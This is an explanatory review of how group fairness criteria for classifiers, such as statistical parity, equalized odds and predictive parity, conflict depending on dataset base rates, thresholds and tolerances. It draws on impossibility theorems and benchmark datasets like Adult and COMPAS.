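# How relationships among fairness criteria depend on the dataset, and whether one fixed set can serve all data

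## Fairness criteria, datasets and the claim to be tested

A group fairness metric measures how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, such as women and men. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) wrote that computer science alone has more than twenty fairness measures and that none of them suits every situation. Some of these metrics rise and fall together from one model to the next, while others conflict, so improving one makes another worse.

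Several research groups have looked for a small set of fairness metrics that could represent the rest. Zhang, Liu and Yao (2024), in *Fairness-aware Multiobjective Evolutionary Learning*, argued that no single set works for all data, because the relationships among the metrics change with the dataset. The dispute is mostly about group fairness. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) lists individual, counterfactual and causal fairness as alternatives, but group metrics are the easiest to compute because most of them need only a model's predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group.

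### The criteria, computed on one example

A confusion matrix counts a classifier's predictions in four cells. True positives and true negatives are the correct predictions. False positives are cases that the classifier wrongly puts in the positive class, and false negatives are positive cases that it misses. The positive class can be a desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan, or an undesirable one, such as a new arrest in crime prediction. To get a group fairness metric, an analyst fills in a separate matrix for each group, computes the same rate from each matrix and compares the results.

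*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) uses an invented lender with 60 orange and 40 blue applicants. If everyone received a loan, 40 orange and 20 blue applicants would repay. The base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, is therefore 0.67 for orange and 0.50 for blue. The model predicts repayment for 36 orange applicants, 28 of them correctly, and for 12 blue applicants, 8 of them correctly. In each group, it misses 12 people who would have repaid.

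| Criterion | Rate that must match | Orange | Blue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group with a positive prediction | 36/60 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and also false positive rate | 0.70 and 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.40 and 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.20 |
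| Predictive parity | Share of positive predictions that are correct | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.11 |

(The running text of the preprint has the two false positive rates the wrong way round. The counts in its own table give 0.40 for orange and 0.20 for blue.)

Statistical parity holds when both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. It ignores who would actually repay, so even a perfectly accurate model fails it when base rates differ. Such a model would approve 67% of the orange group and 50% of the blue group. Equal opportunity holds when both groups have the same true positive rate, which is the share of repayers correctly predicted to repay. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, which is the share of defaulters wrongly predicted to repay. Predictive parity holds when positive predictions are correct equally often in both groups.

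A criterion can require exact equality or allow a tolerance. The loan model fails all four criteria if equality must be exact. With a tolerance of 0.15, it passes predictive parity but still fails the other three, so whether the lender counts as fair depends on the criterion. Results on real data can also differ by criterion. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) tested one classifier on German credit records and found that it satisfied predictive parity but failed statistical parity.

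Calibration applies to models that produce a score, such as a probability of repayment, instead of a yes or no. It holds when people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. If half of the orange applicants with a score of 0.6 repay, half of the blue applicants with that score must repay too. A stricter version, which Garg and colleagues call well-calibration, also requires the score to equal the chance, so that 60% of those applicants repay. Calibration cannot be computed for the loan example because it has only yes-or-no predictions.

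### From a metric to a training objective

Zhang and colleagues convert 25 fairness metrics into objectives that training can minimize, each with a best value of zero. For differences between two rates, they take the absolute value. For ratios, they subtract the smaller of the ratio and its inverse from one. In the loan example, the false positive rates are 0.40 and 0.20, so the difference objective is 0.20. The ratio is 2 or 0.5, depending on which group comes first, and the ratio objective is 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 either way. The 25 metrics also include measures of inequality from economics, such as the Theil index, which they leave unchanged because a lower value is already better.

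The conversion discards the direction of the unfairness. A gap of 0.30 in the true positive rate counts the same whether it favours orange or blue applicants. A study of how metrics relate can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it uses signed metrics or their objectives. A repayer the model fails to recognise is a false negative, so the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. In the loan example, the signed difference, orange minus blue, is +0.30 for the true positive rate and −0.30 for the false negative rate. Over any collection of models, these two signed metrics have a correlation of exactly −1 (unless they never vary), which looks like total conflict. But their absolute gaps are equal, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount.

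The same criterion can also have several metrics. For equalized odds, Le Quy and colleagues add the absolute gaps in the true and false positive rates, which gives 0.50 for the loan model. Zhang and colleagues list a metric that averages the two gaps, which gives 0.25. The figures differ only because one is a sum and the other an average, though a reader who compared them across papers might think they reflect a disagreement about fairness.

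### Identities, base-rate constraints and observed correlations

An identity is a relationship that follows from the definitions of two metrics, so it holds in every dataset and under any training method. For example, the absolute gaps in true positive and false negative rates are always equal, and the summed gap for equalized odds is always twice the averaged gap. An identity can fail when the metrics change form, such as from gaps to ratios. In the loan example, the ratio-based objectives for true positive and false negative rates are related but not equal. The smaller ratio of the groups' true positive rates is 0.40/0.70, which gives an objective of 0.43, while the ratio of their false negative rates is 0.30/0.60, which gives 0.50.

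Base-rate constraints follow from probability theory, but their force depends on the groups in question. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reproduces the best-known formula, which applies to each group separately:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate, FPR and TPR are its false and true positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The FPR is 2 × 2/7 × 0.70 = 0.40 for the orange applicants and 1 × 1/2 × 0.40 = 0.20 for the blue applicants. These match the table above.

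Suppose the lender builds a new model with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a PPV of 0.80 in both groups. It satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity exactly. The formula then fixes the false positive rates at 0.30 for orange and 0.15 for blue, so the model fails equalized odds. If the base rates had been equal, the false positive rates would have matched and the model would have met all three criteria. The same formula applies to every dataset, but the amount of conflict it imposes depends on p, which varies between datasets. Garg and colleagues derive several constraints of this sort. Another is the clash between statistical parity and equalized odds under unequal base rates, which is the subject of *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026).

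An observed correlation is a tendency of two metrics to rise and fall together across a collection of trained models. Finding one requires training the models and measuring them, because it can't be derived on paper. For example, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applies eight methods for reducing bias to 32 tasks each, which gives 256 changes in the value of every metric. It measures correlation with Spearman's coefficient, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Three fairness metrics were positively correlated with one another: statistical parity difference, equal opportunity difference, and average odds difference, which is the mean of the gaps in the true and false positive rates.

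The average odds difference includes the true positive rate gap, so part of its correlation with equal opportunity follows from its definition. The 256 values are also pooled across all the tasks. The pooled correlation could be positive even if the correlation on some individual task is negative, so a study designed this way cannot show whether the relationship varies with the data.

An observed correlation also depends on the algorithms and settings used to train the models, so a different collection of models trained on the same records might give a different coefficient. Identities hold whatever the dataset or models. If fairness relationships vary with the data, the variation must therefore be in base-rate constraints or in observed correlations, which require different evidence.

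### The benchmark datasets

Much of that evidence comes from a few public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed more than 500 articles on fair machine learning and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS, 35 of German Credit, 19 of Bank Marketing and 17 of Law School. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found Adult in 48 of the studies it covers, and Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, criticize current work for still concentrating on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The Dutch census is less common but useful, because its classes are almost balanced and its base rates differ widely between groups.

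The figures below come from Le Quy and colleagues' counts after cleaning. Some group base rates are calculated from the shares they report.

| Dataset | Records | Positive outcome | Positive overall | Base rate by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US, 1994) | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | 24.8% | Women 11.4%, men 31.3% |
| COMPAS (Florida, 2013–14) | 6,172 | Rearrest within two years | 45.5% | Black defendants 52.3%, white defendants 38.9% |
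| German Credit (1973–75) | 1,000 | Good credit risk | 70.0% | Aged 25 or under 57.9%, older 72.8% |
| Bank Marketing (Portugal, 2008–13) | 45,211 | Client takes out a term deposit | 11.7% | Unmarried 14.1%, married 10.1% |
| Law School (US, 1991) | 20,798 | Student passes the bar exam | 89.0% | White 92.1%, non-white 72.3% |
| Dutch census (2001) | 60,420 | High-level occupation | 47.6% | Men 62.6%, women 32.7% |

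These base rates limit which fairness criteria a model can satisfy at the same time. If a model for the Bank data had the same true positive rate and the same PPV for married and unmarried clients, then by the formula above its false positive rate would be about 1.5 times as high for unmarried clients as for married ones. The corresponding factor is about 3.4 for men and women in the Dutch census and about 4.5 for white and non-white law students. The factor is larger for the law students, even though their base rates are closer together, because the formula uses the odds p/(1 − p), which rise steeply as a base rate nears 100%.

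Le Quy and colleagues also trained one plain logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on each dataset. The statistical parity gaps on COMPAS and the Dutch census were nearly the same, at 0.34 and 0.36, but the summed gaps for equalized odds differed widely, at 0.65 and 0.37. With one model and one split per dataset, this is only an illustration. It doesn't show whether the two metrics would rise and fall together over many models on the same data.

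In this literature, "dataset" means a dataset plus a choice of groups. Le Quy and colleagues group defendants and law students by race, while Zhang and colleagues group both by gender. In German Credit, the base rates of younger and older borrowers differ by 15 percentage points, and those of women and men, as usually coded, by 7 or 8. Simson and colleagues' corpus has 44 datasets but 136 scenarios, one for each choice of groups within a dataset. Versions of a dataset with the same name can also contain different records. For example, Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021), in *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations*, used a version of the Bank data with 41,188 clients.

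A difference between two benchmarks may come from their populations or from how the files were prepared. Fabris and colleagues point out that the $50,000 threshold in Adult is arbitrary and that measured fairness is very sensitive to it. Changing the threshold would change the base rates for the same people. COMPAS labels record arrests rather than crimes, so policing practice affects the dataset's base rates. In German Credit, the borrower's sex cannot be recovered because one code covers both women who are or have been married and single men. Many studies have nonetheless used the dataset to compare men and women.

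### The claim

Zhang and colleagues start from the premise that fairness objectives may relate to one another differently when the characteristics of the data differ. They conclude that there is "no universally applicable 'perfect' subset", meaning that no selection of objectives can adequately represent all the others on every dataset. They use this to support a training method that reselects its objectives during training instead of using a fixed list.

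Zhang and colleagues cite Garg and colleagues for the premise. That paper is purely mathematical and uses invented numbers, with no benchmark dataset and no correlation between trained models, so it supports the premise only for base-rate constraints. Elsewhere in the article, Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that some metrics are positively correlated in one dataset and negatively correlated in another. They again cite Garg and colleagues, along with Anahideh and colleagues, who measured correlations on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank. Of the two papers, only the one by Anahideh and colleagues can support a claim about observed correlations.

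The conclusion also requires more than variation in the correlations between metrics. If two metrics have a correlation of 0.9 on one dataset and 0.6 on another, either could still stand in for the other on both. But if the correlation changed sign, a developer who improved one metric would make the omitted one worse wherever the correlation was negative. Some metrics are also related by identities that hold on every dataset. For example, a subset that includes the gap in true positive rates always represents the gap in false negative rates.

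Taken literally, the conclusion is too strong. Here, a subset represents a metric if it contains that metric or one that correlates strongly and positively with it. If one subset represents every metric on Adult and another does so on COMPAS, the two combined do so on both. Adding more datasets may enlarge the set, at worst until it contains every metric, so some fixed set always works. The open question is how small a representative subset can be and still work on data that nobody used to choose it. Size matters in practice, since Zhang and colleagues got worse results on 9 of their 12 datasets when they trained on all 26 objectives (accuracy and the 25 fairness objectives) than when their method chose a few.

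## What the mathematics shows about base rates and thresholds

The conflicts among statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity come from one equation about true positives. There are two ways to work out what share of a group they make up. One is to take everyone with a positive prediction and count how many are truly positive. The other is to take everyone whose true outcome is positive and count how many the model recognises. Both must give the same answer, so in each group:

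PPV × selection rate = TPR × base rate

The selection rate is the share of the group with a positive prediction. In the loan example, 28 of the 60 orange applicants are true positives, so both sides of the equation equal 0.47 (0.78 × 0.60 and 0.70 × 0.67). For the blue applicants, both sides equal 0.20.

Garg and colleagues point out that each term except the last belongs to a fairness criterion. Predictive parity compares groups on PPV, statistical parity on selection rate, and equalized odds on TPR, along with FPR. The last term, the base rate, comes from the data. If two groups have different base rates, at least one of the other three terms must also differ, unless the model has no true positives.

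### What each combination of criteria requires

**All three criteria.** If a model satisfies statistical parity and has the same TPR in both groups, then by the equation the gap in PPV is the TPR times the gap in base rates, divided by the selection rate. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, a TPR of 0.8 and a selection rate of 0.5, the PPVs are 0.96 and 0.48. Even a perfect model fails statistical parity when base rates differ.

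If a model satisfies both statistical parity (equal selection rates) and predictive parity (equal PPV), TPR × base rate must also be equal across groups, so the groups' true positive rates are inversely proportional to their base rates. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the first group's TPR is half the second's, so the model misses at least half of the first group's actual positives. Garg and colleagues consider the pair workable when the base rates are close and of limited use when they are far apart. Some authors define predictive parity more strictly and also require equal negative predictive value (NPV), which generally makes the two criteria incompatible. Selection rate, PPV and NPV together determine a group's base rate, so groups that match on all three must have the same base rate.

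**Equalized odds and predictive parity.** Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these conflict when base rates differ. Her formula is the one given earlier for the false positive rate, and it can take this form:

p/(1 − p) = FPR/TPR × PPV/(1 − PPV)

If TPR, FPR and PPV are each the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same as well. Garg and colleagues name perfect prediction as the exception, but *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) states the exceptions more exactly as models with no false positives or no true positives. For example, a lender that approves half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters has a TPR of 0.5, an FPR of 0 and a PPV of 1 in both groups. It satisfies both criteria at any base rates, even though its predictions are not perfect.

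Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR. Their selection rates then differ by (TPR − FPR) × the gap in base rates. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, which is possible here only if the base rates are equal or the model selects actual positives and actual negatives at the same rate (TPR = FPR). *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* gives an example with 8,000 invented mortgage applicants. The base rates are 0.33 for experienced workers and 0.10 for young ones, and the model approves 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups. It satisfies both criteria, but it identifies repayers no better than random approval would.

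The three researchers who wrote that paper work at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security. They recommend comparing the groups' base rates before relying on statistical parity, which many legal and professional frameworks use because it needs no information about true outcomes. But a base rate is calculated from true outcomes, so an organisation that lacks outcome data would have to estimate it from another source.

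### The same error rates on different datasets

A model with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups satisfies equalized odds exactly. On a dataset with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, it selects 56% of the first group and 38% of the second, a gap of 0.18. The PPVs are 0.86 and 0.63, a gap of about 0.23. On a dataset with base rates of 0.51 and 0.49, the same error rates give a selection gap of about 0.012 and a PPV gap of about 0.013. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model meets demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity on the second dataset, but only equalized odds on the first.

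The table below applies the same calculation to the benchmark datasets, using the group base rates that Le Quy and colleagues counted. The third column gives the highest TPR that the group with the higher base rate can have when both statistical parity and predictive parity hold. The last two columns assume a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups.

| Dataset | Base rates | Highest TPR under statistical and predictive parity | Selection gap under equalized odds | PPV gap under equalized odds |
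|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (men, women) | 0.313, 0.114 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| COMPAS (Black, white) | 0.523, 0.389 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| German Credit (older, younger) | 0.728, 0.579 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Bank Marketing (unmarried, married) | 0.141, 0.101 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Law School (white, non-white) | 0.921, 0.723 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Dutch census (men, women) | 0.626, 0.327 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

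Adult and Law School have almost the same gap in base rates, about 20 percentage points, and therefore the same selection gap. But the PPV gap is more than four times as large on Adult. When nearly everyone in both groups is positive, as in Law School, most positive predictions are correct in either group. When positives are rare, false positives make up much of the selected group, and a modest difference in base rates changes the PPV a lot. Predicting which criteria will conflict therefore requires knowing the level of the base rates as well as the gap between them.

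These figures describe single models. To see how two metrics move together, it helps to split the selection gap into parts, as *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) does. With every gap taken as group 1 minus group 2:

selection gap = p₁ × (TPR gap) + (1 − p₁) × (FPR gap) + (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR₂ − FPR₂)

In the loan example, with orange as group 1, the three terms are 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, which add up to the selection gap of 0.30. Equalized odds makes the first two terms zero but leaves the third, which comes from the base rates. When base rates differ and the model is better than chance, the selection gap can be zero only if the first two terms cancel the third. This requires a lower TPR or a lower FPR in the group with the higher base rate.

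As a result, the same change to a model can bring two criteria closer together on one dataset and push them apart on another. Suppose a developer varies only group 1's TPR, keeping group 2's TPR at 0.8 and both groups' false positive rates at 0.2. All gaps in this table are absolute values, as in a fairness objective.

| Group 1's TPR | TPR gap | Selection gap, base rates 0.6 and 0.3 | Selection gap, base rates 0.51 and 0.49 |
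|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

As the TPR gap shrinks, the selection gap grows on the first dataset and shrinks on the second. Over these four models, the correlation between the two objectives is −1 on the first dataset and about +0.99 on the second. Each model has the same error rates on both datasets, so the base rates alone account for the change of sign.

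The result also depends on the range of models. If group 1's TPR varied between 0.8 and 1.0 instead, the two gaps would grow together on both datasets. Real training algorithms may produce models in either range, and they usually change several rates at once. The equations can therefore explain how an observed correlation might change sign, but they do not show that any observed correlation has done so.

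### Moving the threshold on a calibrated score

Many classifiers compute a score and then give a positive prediction to everyone above a threshold. Changing the threshold can also change the relationship between criteria, even when the data and the scores stay the same. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a separate example of 100 orange and 100 blue loan applicants and a score that takes only three values.

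| Score | Orange applicants (of whom positive) | Blue applicants (of whom positive) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 (16) | 40 (16) |
| 0.50 | 20 (10) | 40 (20) |
| 0.75 | 40 (30) | 20 (15) |

The score is calibrated, and the base rates are close, at 0.56 and 0.51. The next table gives the rates that result from two choices of threshold.

| Threshold | Group | Selected | PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
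| 0.49 | Orange | 60 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 0.49 | Blue | 60 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.55 | Orange | 40 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.55 | Blue | 20 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The model satisfies statistical parity but fails predictive parity at 0.49. At 0.55 it satisfies predictive parity, but the selection gap is 0.20 and the gap in true positive rates grows from about 0.03 to 0.24.

This happens because the two groups' scores are distributed differently. The PPV above a threshold is the average of the chances of a positive outcome at each score above it, weighted by how many people have that score. At 0.49, two thirds of the selected orange applicants have the higher score of 0.75, compared with one third of the selected blue applicants, so the orange PPV is higher. At 0.55, only one score is above the threshold, so the weights no longer matter. Two datasets with identical base rates could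 therefore differ in which criteria agree if their scores are distributed differently. Two studies of one dataset could also disagree because they used different thresholds.

### The impossibility theorems

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces results of this kind to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, when several researchers proposed definitions of a fair test and found that the definitions could not all be satisfied at once. Interest revived in 2016 because of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity.

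Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true of the same tool, and that predictive parity made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable given the groups' base rates. Her version of the COMPAS data has 6,150 defendants, with base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. She compared the groups at every possible cutoff for the high-risk label and found that PPV was about the same at cutoffs of 4 and above, while the false positive and false negative rates differed across the range. By her formula, at any cutoff where the PPVs match, the ratio of FPR to TPR must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. In Garg and colleagues' invented data, by contrast, predictive parity depended on the cutoff, so sensitivity to the cutoff also varies with the data.

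The other well-known theorem concerns scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- In each group, the score equals the chance of a positive outcome (the stricter version of calibration).
- People whose true outcome is positive have the same average score in both groups.
- People whose true outcome is negative have the same average score in both groups.

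The last two conditions are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives. The first condition makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The last two conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so the base rates must be the same as well. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the right-hand side becomes 0/0 and every prediction is correct.

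This exception is narrower than the one for yes-or-no predictions. The lender that approves half of the repayers and no defaulters satisfies predictive parity because that criterion depends only on approved applicants. Calibration also depends on rejected applicants, and among them the share who would have repaid is larger in the group with the higher base rate. The lender's decisions, treated as a two-value score, are therefore not calibrated.

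Whether statistical parity conflicts with calibration depends on how parity is defined. Kleinberg and colleagues define it as equal average scores and show that it conflicts with calibration whenever base rates differ. Garg and colleagues use the usual definition, equal shares of positive predictions, and find no necessary conflict. Their example is consistent with both results if its lowest score is changed from 0.25 to 0.4, which makes every score equal to the actual chance of a positive outcome. The groups' average scores are then 0.56 and 0.51, which fails the first definition, but a threshold of 0.49 still selects 60 people from each group, which meets the second.

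### When approximate equality is enough

When fairness criteria must hold exactly, a tiny difference in base rates can limit a classifier about as much as a large one. Kim and colleagues computed the best accuracy that any classifier could reach under given fairness conditions. They put the confusion matrices of both groups into a single list of eight numbers, so that most fairness criteria become simple equations and a computer can check whether any valid list satisfies them. On a synthetic dataset with a small base-rate gap, requiring both equalized odds and statistical parity reduced that maximum about as much as on a dataset with a larger gap, because any gap forces TPR to equal FPR. The size of the gap mattered when they allowed some deviation from the criteria. For sets of criteria that cannot all hold exactly, the conflict appeared on the small-gap dataset only at a much stricter tolerance.

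Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. If the three conditions hold to within a small error, then either the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. But the theorem guarantees only that one of these approximations gets closer to exact as the error shrinks to zero, so it doesn't determine whether a 10-point gap in base rates is small enough for all three conditions to hold to within 5 points.

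Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, set out to answer that question. They argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and may accept a gap of 2%, 5% or even 10%. Their simplest result uses equal accuracy in place of predictive parity, alongside equal false positive and false negative rates. With a tolerance t for each gap and a base-rate gap d, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that can meet the three conditions is:

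4t/d − 4t²/d²

At a tolerance of 0.05, the share of combinations is 56% for a base-rate gap of 0.3, 75% for a gap of 0.2, and 100% for gaps of 0.1 or less. The conflict is mild because a model whose two error rates are equal has the same accuracy at any base rate. The formula does not account for model quality, so it includes some combinations with very high error rates.

Predictive parity is harder to satisfy, and Bell and colleagues found no such formula for it, so they counted feasible combinations on a grid covering all pairs of base rates. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.10. At a tolerance of 0.05, there were still many feasible combinations when the base rates differed by up to 20 percentage points. Feasible combinations were most common near base rates of 0.5, so groups at 0.4 and 0.5 had more than groups at 0.1 and 0.2. This agrees with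 the benchmark calculation above, in which low base rates produced large PPV gaps.

They then tested five real datasets, among them Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Taiwanese loans and US census surveys. For 32 combinations of a prediction task and a choice of groups, a computer searched for a set of people to select that would bring the false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs close together. In the main runs, 30% of the people selected had to be false positives. The search failed at every selection size in only three of the 32 cases. The results again depended on the level of the base rates:

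| Task and groups | Base rates | Gap (points) | Share of people selected at which a fair set exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian language exam, by sex | 4.3%, 10.7% | 6.4 | None |
| Mathematics exam, rural and urban | 39.9%, 28.1% | 11.8 | 5% to 90% |
| German exam, rural and urban | 27.0%, 8.6% | 18.4 | None |
| US travel time, by race (four groups) | 48.5% to 69.2% | 20.6 | 5% to 55% |

A base-rate gap of 6.4 points was too wide for all the criteria to hold on one task, while a gap of more than 20 points was manageable on another. Bell and colleagues also proved that the largest base-rate gap between groups is at least as wide when people are divided by two attributes at once, such as race and sex, as when they are divided by one. A wider gap leaves less room for all the criteria to hold.

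The experiment is seriously limited because the search used everyone's true outcome and could select any set of people. Bell and colleagues reason that a model which selects that set must exist, since a function could list its members. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that this assumes classifiers can assign any labels to the test data. A real model has to use features that predict the outcome imperfectly. The 29 successes therefore show that the base rates allowed a fair selection, but a trained model might still be unable to make it.

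Jiang and Dobriban offer stronger evidence because they start from a trained classifier. They vary its threshold separately in each group, choosing at random between thresholds where necessary, to find which pairs of TPR and FPR each group can reach. They then search these pairs for the combination that meets the chosen tolerances and loses the least accuracy, and adjust the original predictions to match. On COMPAS and on a US census dataset for predicting income, the adjusted classifiers approximately satisfied statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. Few predictions had to change, and the loss of accuracy was close to the smallest possible. The method uses each person's group to make decisions, which some applications may not permit.

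Tolerances still have a floor. For yes-or-no predictions, Smola and Smola prove that:

selection gap + the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

Here TPR − FPR measures how informative the predictions are, and the inequality holds whichever group's value is used. When TPR − FPR is 0.6, the left side must be at least 0.18 for the first invented dataset above and 0.012 for the second, and it equals these values for the model that satisfies equalized odds. If a developer allows each gap to be at most 0.05, the left side can be at most 0.10, so the base rates can differ by at most about 17 percentage points for a model with a TPR − FPR of 0.6. COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing fall within that limit, but Adult, Law School and the Dutch census exceed it. A less informative model could keep the gaps within 0.05 on those three as well, though on Adult its TPR − FPR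 could be at most about 0.5.

All of these results take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider cases in which people respond to the classifier, for instance by complying with a rule because they expect an audit. In their model, an institution first equalizes the groups' true and false positive rates, then adjusts the consequences of a decision, such as the size of a fine, until both groups behave alike. Under mild conditions the base rates become equal, and equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. However, the same decision may carry a larger penalty or reward for one group than for the other. The argument is theoretical and applies only where people can change the outcome that the classifier predicts. In those cases, a base-rate constraint measured before a system is in use may become weaker or stronger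 afterwards.

### Whether a finite list of criteria can be complete

Smola and Smola treat a fairness criterion as a comparison between two groups' averages of some function of people's features. Their main theorem is that if the groups' features are distributed differently in any way, a model that satisfies a fixed set of such criteria, however large, always violates another. Unlike the earlier impossibility results, this theorem holds even when base rates are equal.

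The theorem does not rule out a small set that represents the usual metrics. It covers an unlimited variety of criteria, including many that nobody has proposed as a standard of fairness, whereas Zhang and colleagues want to represent only 25. Smola and Smola acknowledge that a limited number of checks can certify a limited family of criteria.

They also work out which criteria would be best if only a few were allowed. These follow the directions in which the features vary most across both groups combined, so they have to be computed for each dataset. On COMPAS, two such criteria were enough to make the remaining difference between Black and white defendants too small to measure.

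## Controlled studies that isolate the effect of the data

Observed correlations between fairness metrics depend on the learning algorithm as well as the data. Two metrics may therefore agree on one benchmark and conflict on another because the algorithm produced different kinds of models. A researcher can rule this out by removing the learning algorithm from the comparison or by using the same one on every dataset.

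### Every possible confusion matrix

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) generated all 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 hypothetical people among the eight cells of two confusion matrices, one for each group, instead of using an algorithm and a real dataset. For each division, they computed six fairness metrics, the signed gaps between the groups in accuracy, selection rate, TPR, FPR, PPV and NPV. They then compared the distribution of each metric at different class balances (the share of all people whose true outcome is positive) and different group ratios (the share of people in the protected group).

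They treated every possibility as equally likely, so the distributions show which values the arithmetic favours before any classifier exists. They checked each metric for eight properties. The metrics fall into three pairs with nearly identical results:

| Property | Gaps in accuracy and selection rate | Gaps in TPR and FPR | Gaps in PPV and NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution at every class balance | No | No | No |
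| Same distribution at every group ratio | No | Yes | No |
| Many distinct values at every ratio | Yes | No | No |
| Distribution symmetrical around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same distribution if the classes swap proportions | Yes | No | No |
| Same distribution if the groups swap proportions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nearly constant chance of exact equality | Yes | No | No |
| Undefined values | Only if a group is empty | Frequent at extreme group ratios, and when the relevant class is rare | Frequent at extreme group ratios |

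Every metric's distribution changes when the class balance changes. When the group ratio changes, only the distributions of the TPR and FPR gaps stay the same, although extreme ratios make these gaps undefined more often.

The chance of "perfect fairness", meaning a gap of exactly zero, depends on the denominators. A selection rate divides by the size of the group, which doesn't depend on class balance, while a TPR divides by the number of positives in the group. If each group has 14 positives, its TPR can take 15 values, and if these are equally likely, two groups match by chance one time in 15. If each group has a single positive, its TPR is either 0 or 1, and the groups match half the time. Rare positives therefore make exact equal opportunity much more likely, even though the classifier is no fairer. Rare negatives likewise make exactly equal FPRs more likely.

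The effect shrinks as the counts grow. With 1,000 positives in each group, the chance of an exact match is about 0.1%. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often perfect fairness and undefined values occur, and that real classifiers do not produce all confusion matrices equally often. They preferred the approach with the fewest assumptions.

To see whether the pattern appears in practice, the researchers trained six standard classifiers on samples of 1,100 Adult records. They varied the share of positives from 1% to 99%, kept equal numbers of women and men, and repeated each evaluation on 50 random splits. Women and men had the same base rate in every sample, so a sample with 10% positives had 55 women and 55 men with high incomes. (The example in the paper describes a different sample, with 10% women and 50% positives.) The constraints that come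 from unequal base rates therefore do not apply, and any remaining effect must come from the class balance.

The accuracy and selection gaps were the most stable. The TPR gap became unstable when positives were rare, and the FPR gap when negatives were rare. At 1% positives, a test set contains only about four positive people, or two per group, so a single prediction can move a group's TPR by 50 percentage points. The PPV and NPV gaps were even less stable. The group ratio made little difference. The selection gap may have been stable partly because a model that selects almost nobody has a selection gap close to zero. At 1% positives, the random forest, one of the six classifiers, identified only 3% of the positives on average.

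Brzezinski and colleagues recommend accuracy equality and statistical parity as the most reliable measures for imbalanced data. Their advice concerns statistical noise, so a hospital worried about missed diagnoses still needs to compare true positive rates, even if it has to collect more cases to do so.

The study examines each metric separately, so it offers only indirect evidence about which metrics agree. If positives are so rare that a TPR gap can take only a few values, the gap cannot closely follow a metric that changes smoothly. Their observed correlation would then be weaker than on a dataset with many positives, even if the underlying relationship were the same.

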